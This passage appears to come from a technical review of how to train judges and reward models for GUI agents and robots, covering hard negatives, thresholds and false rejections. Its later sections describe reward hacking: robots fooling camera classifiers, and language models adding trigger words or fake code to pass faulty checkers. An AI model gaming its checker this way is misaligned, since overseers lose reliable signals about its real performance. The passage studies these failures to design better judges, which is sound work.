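| 0.7 to 1.0 | 65.6% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 62.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 56.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 49.0% | 11.0% |

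Each harder stage reduced false acceptances and increased false rejections. A second judge, ReasonEval-7B, showed the same pattern. It accepted 78.8% of wrong steps after the first stage and 61.7% after the last, while its false rejections rose from 4.2% to 13.6%. The later stages also added more training, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Even so, a developer who adds hard negatives should expect more false rejections and check for them after every stage.

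The overall share of wrong examples is a separate setting. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) reports that a phone agent's step success rose from 42.6% to 45.5% when the share of failure examples in its training set went from zero to 30%. That agent was learning both to act and to check its own actions, so the best share for a separate judge could be quite different.

### A starting recipe

A judge that answers yes or no and blocks actions can start with cross-entropy and four wrong actions per right one. A judge that compares separate encodings and only has to choose among candidates can start with InfoNCE and 16 wrong actions per right one. Each part of these setups has some support, but no study has tested the parts together. Because the evidence on the losses conflicts, training a second version with the other loss on the same data is worthwhile.

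A quarter of the wrong actions can be easy, half moderate and a quarter hard, as in the chatbot experiment. For the booking page, a set of four could be pressing Home, opening the snack menu, tapping Friday again and tapping "Confirm seats" with Friday selected. Hard wrong actions should come from agents' real mistakes where possible, and a person should check any that score above the right action before the judge trains on them. The right actions need to vary too, and should include tapping the calendar icon and tapping "Confirm seats" with Saturday selected.

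A new judge can train for one pass on the easy and moderate negatives and then for two passes on all three grades mixed. A judge that already works reasonably well can skip the first pass. In either case, easy negatives should stay in the mix to the end, but training should not finish on them alone.

After each pass, the developer should count false acceptances and false rejections on the same held-out actions, counting unusual right actions separately. If false rejections rise and false acceptances barely fall, the developer can replace half of the hard negatives with moderate ones in the next run and keep everything else the same. If the judge then rejects fewer right actions and catches as many wrong ones, the original share of hard negatives was too high, or too many of them had the wrong label.

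## Measuring how often correct actions are rejected

A judge's accuracy on wrong actions rises when it learns what makes them wrong, but also when it simply rejects more actions. Overall accuracy has the same weakness when most of the actions are wrong. A judge that rejected all 18,192 candidates in BBBench, the phone-screen benchmark of Sun and colleagues, would be 87.6% accurate. One that accepted only the most efficient actions and rejected all 652 valid detours, such as reaching Saturday through the calendar icon, would be 96.4% accurate. To find out whether hard negatives make a judge reject correct actions, a developer has to count those rejections separately.

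### Comparing judges at the same rate of false acceptance

Two judges are hard to compare if one accepts fewer wrong actions and the other rejects fewer correct ones. The developer can set each judge's threshold so that both accept the same share of hard negatives, say 10%, and then compare how many correct actions each one rejects. The developer should choose the thresholds on one set of labelled actions and count the errors on another, because a threshold fitted to the test actions will look better than it is.

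Suppose judge A was trained on easy and moderate negatives, and judge B was trained on hard ones as well. The test has 500 hard negatives, 1,000 ordinary correct actions such as tapping Saturday, and 200 hard positives such as tapping the calendar icon. The figures are invented.

| Judge | Threshold | Hard negatives accepted | Ordinary right actions refused | Hard positives refused | All right actions refused |
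|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 40% | 3% | 12% | 4.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 10% | 6% | 45% | 12.5% |
| A | 0.8 | 10% | 12% | 35% | 15.8% |

At a threshold of 0.5, B could be better than A at telling right actions from wrong ones, or just stricter. With a threshold of 0.8, A rejects twice as many ordinary correct actions as B, so B is better on those and the hard negatives helped. But B also rejects more hard positives than A does, so it has partly learned to reject actions for taking unusual routes. The last column barely reflects this because hard positives are only a sixth of the correct actions.

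The test also needs enough hard positives to estimate the rejection rate precisely. If a judge rejects 90 of 200, its true rejection rate is probably between 38% and 52%. If it rejects 9 of 20, the range is 23% to 68%, which is too wide to compare most judges. A developer also learns less from many hard positives from the same few screens than from the same number from different screens.

A judge that only answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust. Its developer can score each action by the model's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no", or report both error rates together.

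### How the training mix shifts the threshold

A score of 0.5 means even odds only if wrong actions are as common in use as they were in training. Suppose the training set has k wrong actions for each right one, and in use there are u right actions for each wrong one. Let L be how many times more common a certain kind of action is among right actions than among wrong ones. The odds that such an action is right are L/k in training and L × u in use. Even odds in use means that L = 1/u, and a judge that fits its training data then gives the action a score of

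1 / (1 + k × u)

If the training data has 16 wrong actions for each right one, but right and wrong actions are equally common in use, an action with even odds of being right scores 1/17, or about 0.06. If the developer leaves the threshold at 0.5, the judge rejects any action less than 94% likely to be right. The next table gives the even-odds score for other mixes. The mix in its last column is close to that of the benchmark of real runs, where about 9% of the steps were errors.

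| Wrong actions per right one in training | Equal numbers in use | Ten right actions per wrong one in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

A judge can therefore reject many correct actions after training on more negatives, even if it ranks actions as well as before. Lowering the threshold fixes this without retraining. The formula applies to cross-entropy but not to InfoNCE, which doesn't tie scores to probabilities. It also assumes that the wrong actions in training are of the same kinds as those in use. A training set with an unusually large share of hard negatives breaks that assumption. Training on it lowers the scores of actions that resemble hard negatives more than those of other actions, and no single threshold can correct for that. The formula can help spot a badly placed threshold, but the final threshold should be set using labelled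 actions collected in use.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Li and colleagues trained their domain judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 for a false acceptance and −0.2 for a false rejection. They penalise false acceptances more because accepted actions go back into the training data, where a wrong one could do further harm.

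If an action has probability p of being right, accepting it earns p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, and refusing it earns (1 − p) − 0.2p. Accepting is better when

1.5p − 0.5 > 1 − 1.2p, which means p > 1.5/2.7 = 0.556

The penalty for a false acceptance is two and a half times the penalty for a false rejection, but the threshold stays close to 0.5 because any mistake also forfeits the +1 for a correct verdict. A false acceptance therefore leaves the reward 1.5 lower than a correct verdict would, and a false rejection leaves it 1.2 lower. If correct verdicts earned nothing, the threshold would be 0.714.

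The mix of right and wrong actions has a larger effect than the penalties. The training set of Li and colleagues has 1.14 right actions per wrong one. If there were ten per wrong one in deployment, a judge with a threshold of 0.556 would reject actions with up to a 92% chance of being right. With equal penalties, it would still reject actions with up to a 90% chance of being right. If such a judge seems too strict, it makes sense to check the class balance before changing the rewards.

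### Small error rates over long tasks

A false-rejection rate that looks low for single steps can affect most long tasks. If a judge refuses 5% of right actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it refuses at least one in a 20-step task is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

To keep that figure to 10%, the judge could reject only about 0.5% of correct actions. Real errors are likely to cluster in certain apps or types of step. At the same average rate, this clustering would affect fewer tasks, but a user who relies on one of those tasks would see it fail repeatedly.

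An agent can still complete a task after a false rejection if another action works. But if using the calendar is the only way to select a date three weeks away, a judge with consistent verdicts will keep rejecting it, and the agent can't complete the task.

Sun and colleagues argue that judges which only accept or reject are brittle because the agent is stuck when the judge rejects every candidate, whereas a judge that ranks candidates always leaves it with one. Their live test on AndroidWorld gives this only weak support. The agent succeeded on 25.5% of tasks without a judge, 29.4% with GUI-Critic-R1 accepting or rejecting its proposals, and 30.2% with the larger version of their ranking judge, BBCritic. With another judge, GAIA, the agent did slightly better when the judge accepted or rejected (27.2%) than when it ranked (26.8%). The benchmark has 116 tasks, so each is worth almost a percentage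 point, and the differences between ranking and accepting or rejecting amount to a task or less.

### Ranking tests in a text simulation

Banerjee tested whether the choice of training loss affects how well a judge separates right actions from wrong ones that closely resemble them. His judge, the Contrastive World Model, is the language model Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on about 8,000 situation-action pairs from simulated school science experiments. An action's score is the log-probability the model assigns to the action's text, given a description of the situation.

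Banerjee paired each right action with 16 wrong ones from his three grades: actions with no effect, actions that the simulator rejects and actions that suit another task. He used the one-word changes only for the test. He trained one classifier with InfoNCE and another with cross-entropy, using the same model and examples for both.

The test had 605 cases, each with one right action and one or more wrong ones. The table shows how often each scorer ranked the right action first.

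| Wrong actions in the test | Cases | InfoNCE | Cross-entropy | Untrained model | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the simulator | 225 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 68.9% | 28.9% |
| Valid in another task | 306 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 24.8% |
| One word changed | 74 | 93.2% | 86.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |

Banerjee's main result is a 6.8-point gap on one-word changes, where the InfoNCE judge got 69 cases right and the other judge got 64. Even if the InfoNCE judge solved every case the other judge did, plus five more, two equally good judges would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16. The ten-case gap on actions from other tasks makes the advantage more believable, but it is still small. Random scores put the right action first in 59.5% of the one-word cases, so many of those cases must have included very few wrong actions.

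Both judges were trained on hard negatives, so the experiment doesn't show what hard negatives contribute. Showing that would require a third judge trained on the same number of easier negatives. The experiment also doesn't measure how often a judge rejects correct actions. A judge can rank the correct action first in every case and still score half of the correct actions below the acceptance threshold the developer later picks.

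The average score gap between right and wrong actions is not a reliable measure of how often a judge rejects correct actions. Over all 605 cases, right actions scored 17.35 above the average wrong action with cross-entropy and 13.10 above it with InfoNCE, but the cross-entropy judge made more mistakes. A judge can widen the average gap by giving absurd actions very low scores without getting better at distinguishing right actions from plausible wrong ones.

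Banerjee also ran the judges alongside simulated tasks, which comes closer to measuring how often correct actions are rejected. At each step, the judge ranked every action the simulator allowed, and Banerjee checked whether the action from an expert's solution was near the top. An agent that kept only the top ten actions would lose the expert's action whenever it ranked below tenth.

| Candidates kept | Familiar tasks, InfoNCE | Unfamiliar tasks, InfoNCE | Unfamiliar tasks, cross-entropy |
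|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 14.5% | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| Top 5 | 33.5% | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| Top 10 | 60.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% |
| Top 20 | 76.1% | 58.2% | 57.3% |

Keeping ten candidates preserved the expert's action in 60% of steps in familiar tasks and about half in unfamiliar ones. The two losses gave nearly equal results in the unfamiliar tasks. Banerjee prefers InfoNCE there because the expert's action scored on average 2.39 below the best alternative, compared with 3.96 for cross-entropy. But the cross-entropy judge's scores were also more widely spread in the first test, so part of that difference may be due to scale. The cross-entropy judge also ranked the expert's action first more often.

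The missing 40 to 50% is not a false-rejection rate. The judge was meant to assess whether an action is feasible, and the simulator had already confirmed that it would accept every candidate, so the judge had little reason to favour the expert's. Some of the higher-ranked actions may have served the task equally well. The expert's wording also didn't always match the simulator's, so Banerjee had to match the two approximately, and some of those matches could be wrong. Measuring false rejections would require checking which discarded actions were useful and whether any useful action remained in the top ten.

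### Valid detours and plausible mistakes

BBBench comes closer to the question because people labelled its right actions whether or not they followed a recording. It has four levels, which the film booking can illustrate:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Advances the task by the most efficient route | Tap Saturday |
| Suboptimal | Advances the task with unnecessary steps | Tap the calendar icon |
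| Semantic distractor | Relates to the task but doesn't advance it | Tap "Confirm seats" with Friday selected |
| Unrelated error | Has nothing to do with the task | Press Home |

For each pair of neighbouring levels, Sun and colleagues calculated how often a judge scores the better action higher than the worse one on the same screen. Ties count as half, so random guessing scores 50%. The boundary between the second and third levels matters most for false rejections, because it separates hard positives from the wrong actions that most resemble them.

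| Judge | Optimal above suboptimal | Suboptimal above distractor | Distractor above unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.7% | 62.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
| BBCritic-7B | 78.7% | 52.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 48.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 74.3% | 46.9% | 57.6% |
| GAIA | 77.2% | 45.7% | 55.3% |

Every judge in the table was much better at ranking the efficient route above a detour than at ranking a detour above a mistake. BBCritic-7B scored 5.8 points higher on the middle boundary than the untrained model it came from, but still only just above chance. Its training set marked many detours as wrong, which probably held it back. The two general models with the best results had no training as action judges. They date from early 2026 or before, so newer models may do better.

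Suppose a judge blocks every action that scores below a threshold, and the developer sets the threshold so that 10% of distractors pass. If the scores of detours and distractors follow bell curves of equal width, a judge at 50% on the middle boundary would refuse 90% of the valid detours. BBCritic-7B, at 52.7%, would refuse about 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 62.5%, about 80%. These estimates are rough, because real scores won't follow these curves exactly and the benchmark compares actions within a screen, whereas a threshold applies to all screens. Still, a judge near chance on this boundary can't block most plausible mistakes without blocking most detours too.

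GAIA's low figure should be treated with more caution. When the task was to subscribe to a YouTube channel, GAIA accepted the "Subscribe" button but wrongly rejected two valid detours. The score recorded for "Subscribe" was −4.66, lower than the −3.98 for clearing the search box, which GAIA correctly rejected, so this score can't have decided the verdicts. Sun and colleagues used the model's raw score for the word "Correct" without comparing it with the score for "Wrong", which may have made GAIA's ranking look worse than its judgement. A test of false rejections should use the same score that decides whether an action passes.

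### Adding right examples that look wrong

Researchers who train models to match captions with pictures have tested how hard negatives affect unusual right answers. They usually start with CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP often misses small changes in wording, so several teams fine-tuned it on captions with one detail wrong, such as "blue grass" for a picture of brown grass. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether the resulting models would still accept a change that kept the caption correct, such as "chestnut grass".

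They added a reworded version of the correct caption to each of about 56,000 test examples, which already had one correct and one wrong caption. Half of the new captions replace a word with a synonym. The others change the order of two phrases, as when "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat". A model passes only if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one. If it scores only one above, it has treated two captions with the same meaning differently. The table gives the results for replaced words.

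| Model | Original caption above the wrong one | Both right captions above it | One above, one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| DAC-LLM, an earlier model trained with hard negatives | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Kamath's model, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Kamath's model, hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

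On the usual test, DAC-LLM scores 26 points higher than CLIP. When the test also counts the reworded caption, the gain shrinks to 2 points. Kamath and colleagues explain that every edit in the training data made the caption wrong, so the model could succeed by detecting edits without learning which ones change the meaning. An action judge could fail in the same way if its training set labels every departure from the recorded route as wrong.

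Training with hard negatives but no hard positives doesn't always cause this harm. Kamath and colleagues' own model, trained this way, passed the stricter test more often than CLIP and was slightly less likely to score the wrong caption between the two right ones. They write that such training makes models more oversensitive in almost all cases, but their figures show this in 11 of 16 comparisons.

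Training with hard negatives also changed the scores. On the replaced-word test, CLIP gave the original correct captions an average score of 0.234. DAC-LLM gave them 0.160, the wrong captions 0.134 and the reworded correct captions 0.131. A filter that accepted scores above 0.2 would have accepted an original correct caption with the average score before this training and rejected it afterwards. A developer who adds hard negatives therefore has to choose a new threshold before comparing false rejections.

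To address this, Kamath and colleagues also trained on hard positives. They had a language model rewrite each of 591,753 captions without changing its meaning, then trained on each original caption together with one hard positive and one hard negative. For replaced words, the share of examples with split captions fell from 21.0% to 16.9%. A little over half of that drop was matched by a rise in examples where both right captions beat the wrong one. The rest was matched by a rise in examples where the wrong caption beat both, so the trained model had also become somewhat more lenient. For reordered phrases, the pass rate rose only from 60.5% to 61.1%.

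Training on one kind of harmless change did little to help with the other. A model trained only on replacements, with both hard positives and hard negatives, passed 55.6% of the reordering tests, while the model trained on both kinds of change passed 61.1%. By analogy, training an action judge to accept the calendar icon may not teach it to accept a keyboard shortcut or a search suggestion, so the hard positives need to cover the kinds of alternative route that agents take.

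Later tests confirmed the problem. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) extends the SugarCrepe benchmark with a second correct caption that words the first one differently but keeps its meaning. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, report that DAC-LLM got 89.4% of the replacement cases right on SugarCrepe, compared with 80.0% for CLIP. On SUGARCREPE++, DAC-LLM got 53.7% and CLIP got 69.5%.

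They also built a staged training method that separates the effect of hard negatives from the effect of extra correct captions. It places two unrelated pictures side by side, joins their captions, and makes a hard negative by swapping a word between the two captions. The table's last column shows an ordinary search task, finding a correct caption for a picture among the top five results.

| Training | Replaced words, both right captions above the wrong one | Swapped words, same measure | Ordinary search |
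|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 69.5% | 45.7% | 74.1% |
| Joined pictures, one right caption | 69.8% | 49.3% | 76.5% |
| Plus one hard negative | 68.7% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| Plus several right captions | 74.2% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Full method | 75.6% | 61.1% | 75.9% |

The hard negative had mixed effects. The extra correct captions improved both measures by more than 5 points but lowered the score on ordinary search by 12.6 points. The full method more than recovered that loss, mainly by training on ordinary single pictures and captions in every second step. Hard positives can therefore also do harm, and a judge trained on them still needs plenty of ordinary examples.

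Peleg and colleagues got most of their gain from captions that describe other details of the picture, and little from reordering the same sentences. Kamath and colleagues, however, had found loosely related captions unhelpful. The results may differ because in DAC-LLM each right caption had its own hard negative, whereas Peleg and colleagues compared all the right captions for a picture with the same hard negative. Their model then had to learn what the right captions have in common that the wrong one lacks. For the film booking, their method would train both the Saturday tap and the calendar icon against the same "Confirm seats" tap with Friday selected.

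Extra positives may help even without hard negatives. In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model, SigLIP, to match each picture with both its whole caption and short phrases from it, such as "a red couch". Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this raised the score on replaced words in the newer benchmark from 73.5% to 79.7%, and on swapped words from 49.8% to 55.2%. Accuracy at naming the main object in a picture fell from 75.9% to 73.5%. Pham and colleagues didn't try adding hard negatives to their method, so the result doesn't show that hard negatives would have done harm.

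All of these tests rank captions, so they don't measure how many right answers a model would reject at a given threshold. Evaluating an action judge requires that measurement. A developer could train two versions on the same negatives and the same number of right actions, but replace some ordinary right actions in one version with hard positives that people have checked. With both thresholds set to accept 10% of hard negatives, the version trained with hard positives should reject fewer calendar-icon taps without rejecting more taps on Saturday. If its advantage disappears once the thresholds are matched, the hard positives have only made the judge more likely to accept any action.

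## Renewing the wrong actions as the agent changes

A fixed set of wrong actions goes out of date once an agent learns from the judge. The agent stops making the errors the judge detects, so a growing share of its remaining errors are ones the judge misses.

Suppose an agent is on the booking page with Friday selected and chooses among three actions. The developer then trains it only on the actions the judge accepted, and the agent learns to choose those actions in the same proportions. The figures are invented.

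| Action | Judge accepts | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap Saturday (right) | 95% | 60% | 84% |
| Open the snack menu | 5% | 30% | 2% |
| "Confirm seats" | 90% | 10% | 13% |

The judge hasn't changed, but its false-acceptance rate has risen from 26% to 78% as the agent has improved. Most of the wrong actions used to be visits to the snack menu, but now 86% of them are "Confirm seats". If the developer teaches the judge to check the date, confirming seats for the wrong day will become rare too, and the next problem might be a booking for the right day at the wrong cinema.

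*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers, mostly for language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. The share of wrong answers that one checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. That result comes from outside reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi found little direct evidence of how a checker's errors change during training.

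### Robots that learn to fool a camera

A robot often has no software signal for success, so developers train a classifier on camera images and use its output as the reward, usually log p(success | image). *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives an early explanation of how this fails. Reinforcement learning moves the robot towards whatever the classifier scores highly, including scenes unlike any in the classifier's training set, where its scores are unreliable. A fixed set of negative examples could prevent this only if it covered everything the camera might see.

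Their remedy is to ask a person about a few selected images:

1. The classifier learns from an initial set of example images.
2. The robot practises for a fixed number of steps, with the classifier's score as its reward.
3. The program picks the unlabelled image with the highest score since the last question.
4. A person says whether it shows success. The program adds the answer to the training set, updates the classifier and lets the robot continue.

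Singh and colleagues found that a common alternative, asking about the images the classifier is least sure of, worked poorly because the aim is to remove false acceptances and only high-scoring images can be false acceptances. The robot finds these images itself, since it is already trying to reach high-scoring states. Each run on a real robot needed 25 to 75 answers, fewer than one for every 200 steps. However, the method is unlikely to find false rejections, because its questions never cover successes with low scores.

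### Labelling every visited state as wrong

In their paper on *SERL*, a software package for training real robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe VICE, a method that produces new negatives without asking a person to label them. VICE adds every state the robot visits to the classifier's training set as a failure and updates the classifier after each round. If the robot finds an image that fools the classifier, that image becomes a negative, its score falls and the robot has to look elsewhere for reward.

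The flaw is that the robot also visits successful states, and VICE labels those as failures too. Suppose training uses equal numbers of positives and negatives. If a kind of image makes up a share g of the success examples and a share v of the visited states, a classifier that fits the labels gives it a score of

g / (g + v)

Suppose an image of a mug on its coaster makes up 10% of the success examples, so g is 10%. While the robot rarely succeeds and v is 0.1%, the image's score is 0.99. The score drops to 0.5 when v reaches 10%, and to 0.25 when v reaches 30%. An image that the classifier wrongly scores as a success has a g of 0, so its score falls to 0. Familiar successes therefore still score higher than failures, which may be enough to guide the robot, but a judge that accepted only scores above 0.5 would reject these successes.

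The classifier does worse on successes that look unlike any of the examples. If no example shows a book in the left-hand slot of a shelf, g is 0 there too, and the classifier learns to treat that success as a failure. It is a hard positive with the wrong label, like the calendar icon in the film booking. Singh and colleagues use a version of VICE that also accounts for how likely the robot was to choose each action. In theory this lets the reward settle at the right value, but it can't supply the missing examples of success.

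They also combined VICE with questions to a person. The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded in ten trials of each task.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

In the combined method, a "no" changes nothing because VICE has already labelled the image as a failure, so only a "yes" adds an example. The improvement over VICE alone therefore seems to come from the successes that people confirmed, which suggests that a judge trained on automatic negatives also needs new positives. The real-robot results come from few trials, but in simulation, with five runs per method, the combination was best or tied for best on all three tasks.

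### Collecting near-misses in advance

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, instead collect hard negatives before training and then freeze the classifier. Their robot does precise assembly, such as inserting a memory module into a computer. For each of four tasks, an operator steered the robot through short runs and held down a button while the task was in a successful state. This produced about 1,500 positive images and 3,000 negative ones. The negatives deliberately include near-misses, such as a module that is only partly inserted, seated unevenly or touching the wrong slot. The robot receives a reward only when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85.

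Labelling with the button is quick, but the operator can mislabel the images closest to the boundary. If the operator presses it half a second late, images of a fully inserted module are labelled negative, even though they look just like the positives.

The trained robots succeeded in 98 to 100% of their final trials, so a frozen classifier can be good enough for this kind of work. The robot starts each attempt already holding the part, within 2 cm of a fixed position, and a person intervenes during training when it goes wrong, so it has few opportunities to reach a scene unlike those in the classifier's training data. A phone agent that can open any app has many more opportunities to do so. Johannsmeier and Narang credit the near-misses with reducing false acceptances, but they did not train a classifier without near-misses for comparison.

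Tian and colleagues argue that failures planned in advance are not enough. One of the reward models they tested, ReWind, learns from successful recordings and altered copies of them. Its target score is t/T for frame t of a successful recording with T frames, and 0 for every frame of an altered copy. In one test, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, but ReWind's score kept rising. Tian and colleagues write that altered recordings can't reproduce the failures that develop when a robot reacts to its own mistakes.

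They want robot operators to keep the failures that occur in routine work instead of discarding them. These failures would improve simulators, the simulators would generate more varied failures for training the reward model, and using the robot would reveal new failures. They argue that examples of failure are needed even if a reward model can report when it is uncertain, because without them it is extremely difficult to calibrate how often the model accepts a failure.

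People don't have to provide all the detailed labels for new failures. Tian and colleagues obtained the moment-by-moment scores that helped on the hardest tasks by having the reward model score each pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with a person's choice of the better attempt, and used the worse attempt as the negative example. These experiments only added failures to a model's prompt, without retraining a reward model on them or using the improved scores to train a robot, so they don't test whether repeatedly renewing the wrong actions prevents exploitation.

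### Retraining judges of screen actions

Wang and colleagues once renewed the training set for their judge, GAIA. The first set had about 270,000 actions proposed by two versions of the agent UI-TARS. For the second round, the agents proposed several actions for each step, and the trained judge picked one. The team compared each chosen action with the recording and added about 41,000 matches and 40,000 mismatches to the original set.

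This finds hard negatives efficiently. When the judge accepts at least one proposed action, it picks from those it accepted, so a wrong choice is a false acceptance.

The second judge was 83.6% accurate and the first was 83.2% accurate. The table shows the percentage of steps that five agents got right without a judge and with each judge choosing among eight proposals. On AndroidControl, the agents received only the overall goal.

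| Agent | GUI Odyssey: no judge | First judge | Second judge | AndroidControl: no judge | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| Doubao | 43.8 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.2 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 63.8 |
| UI-TARS 1.0 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 32.9 | 47.8 | 50.2 | 55.8 | 64.5 | 65.6 |

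UI-TARS 1.5 had the best result, rising from 47.8% to 50.2%, but the average gain from the second round was 1.3 points on GUI Odyssey and 0.9 on AndroidControl, compared with 7.1 and 5.3 from the first judge. When the agents also received a description of each step, the second judge helped two of them slightly and made the other three slightly worse. A judge can get better at choosing among eight proposals without classifying many more of them correctly, which may explain why its accuracy barely changed.

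Part of the measured gain may come from learning the recorded user's habits, as in GAIA's Back-button case. Selecting the judge's apparent mistakes also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 1,000 proposals differ from the recording, and 100 are valid alternatives mislabelled as wrong. If the judge accepts 70 of those and 180 of the 900 real errors, the mislabelled share rises from 10% of all mismatches to 28% of the accepted ones. It is therefore especially important that a person checks the accepted mismatches before training.

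Li and colleagues retrained both the domain judge and the agent in two rounds. In each round, the agent carried out 2,154 tasks on real screens, and the domain judge and GPT-4o assessed its actions. The agent was trained on the approved actions, and the domain judge on the cases where GPT-4o overruled it.

| | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, all apps | 74.1% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
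| Agent, unfamiliar apps | 75.0% | 77.1% | 78.9% |
| Domain judge, all apps | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

The agent's starting score equals the rate at which its actions exactly matched recorded ones, so the judges probably didn't score the agent they helped train. The domain judge's published score combines all its errors, so it doesn't show whether false rejections rose as the judge learned from its mistakes.

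GPT-4o is also a questionable source of corrections. On the earlier test set, adding its review slightly raised accuracy on hard cases but slightly lowered it on moderate ones. If those scores reflect its final verdicts, GPT-4o made more wrong corrections than right ones on moderate cases. If the judge and GPT-4o both accept "Confirm seats" with Friday selected, the judge gets no corrected example, and the agent gets the mistake as an example to copy.

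Neither project shows that renewing the hard negatives caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues increased the training set by 30% and also changed how they selected examples. Li and colleagues added data, selected it by disagreement and took the labels from another model, while the agent was also changing. A fairer test would train three copies of a judge on the same number of new examples from the current agent. The first would receive randomly chosen actions labelled by people, the second would receive actions the old judge had accepted, also labelled by people, and the third would receive the same actions as the second but with GPT-4o's labels. A fourth copy, trained on the same number of additional examples from the old agent, would show whether the new agent's actions matter.

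### What judge errors do to an agent in training

Let a be the judge's false-acceptance rate and b its false-rejection rate. If the judge gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, wrong actions earn a on average and right ones earn 1 − b. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

If the errors are random, the agent can still learn as long as J is above 0, because right actions earn more on average than wrong ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a test of this with a model that writes programs and whose reward was randomly wrong at set rates. The table shows the highest average score on the programs' tests during training.

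| False rejections | 5% false acceptances | 50% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.781 |

A high rate of one kind of error did little harm on its own. With both error rates at 50%, J is 0 and the reward gives no information about whether a program is right. The remaining score of 0.781 presumably reflects what the model could already do, or what it learned from a separate penalty for badly formatted answers. The runs used a single random seed, and the paper warns against concluding that one kind of error is generally worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues (2026) did find a small difference. With J at 0.3, their model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

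Real judges repeat the same mistakes, which makes the kind of error matter much more. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one consistent fault at a time. A model trained with the perfect checker reached 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi.

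When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it. It still did most of the arithmetic properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write what looked like a program, followed by an invented result. A checker that accepted nearly correct answers was accepting almost every answer by about training step 50, so it provided little signal for further improvement.

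These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. The false-acceptance rate at the start did not predict them. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A judge that always accepts "Confirm seats" is therefore dangerous for the film agent, because every booking includes that tap and the agent will try it often. A developer with limited time should first correct false acceptances that are frequent and consistent.

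Consistent false rejections usually did less damage. When the checker rejected right answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually scored about as well as with a perfect checker. An agent could likewise use the row of dates instead of the calendar icon, unless the calendar is the only option. Gupta and Joshi report that false rejections covering a whole domain can also stop progress.

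For computer-use agents, the clearest sign of exploitation is the drift that Wan and colleagues measured, where success rose far more according to the judge than according to the benchmark's own checks. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried to correct the reward instead of the judge. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, sees the instruction and the final screenshot, and decides whether the task is complete. They measured a and b on separate tasks for each operating system and replaced the judge's reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

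(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, an accepted run receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected run receives −0.14. Averaged over the judge's errors, the reward is 1 for successful runs and 0 for failed runs, as it would be with a perfect judge.

With this correction, success rose from 28.3% to 43.2% on OSWorld, from 33.1% to 44.2% on a Windows benchmark and from 8.4% to 20.3% on a Mac one. On average, the corrected reward did 5.1 points better than the raw one. But the formula only shifts and stretches the reward, so an accepted run always earns more than a rejected one. If the judge consistently accepts a booking for Friday, that booking earns 1.29 every time. So the correction may help the agent learn from a noisy judge, but it can't remove an error the agent has learned to exploit.

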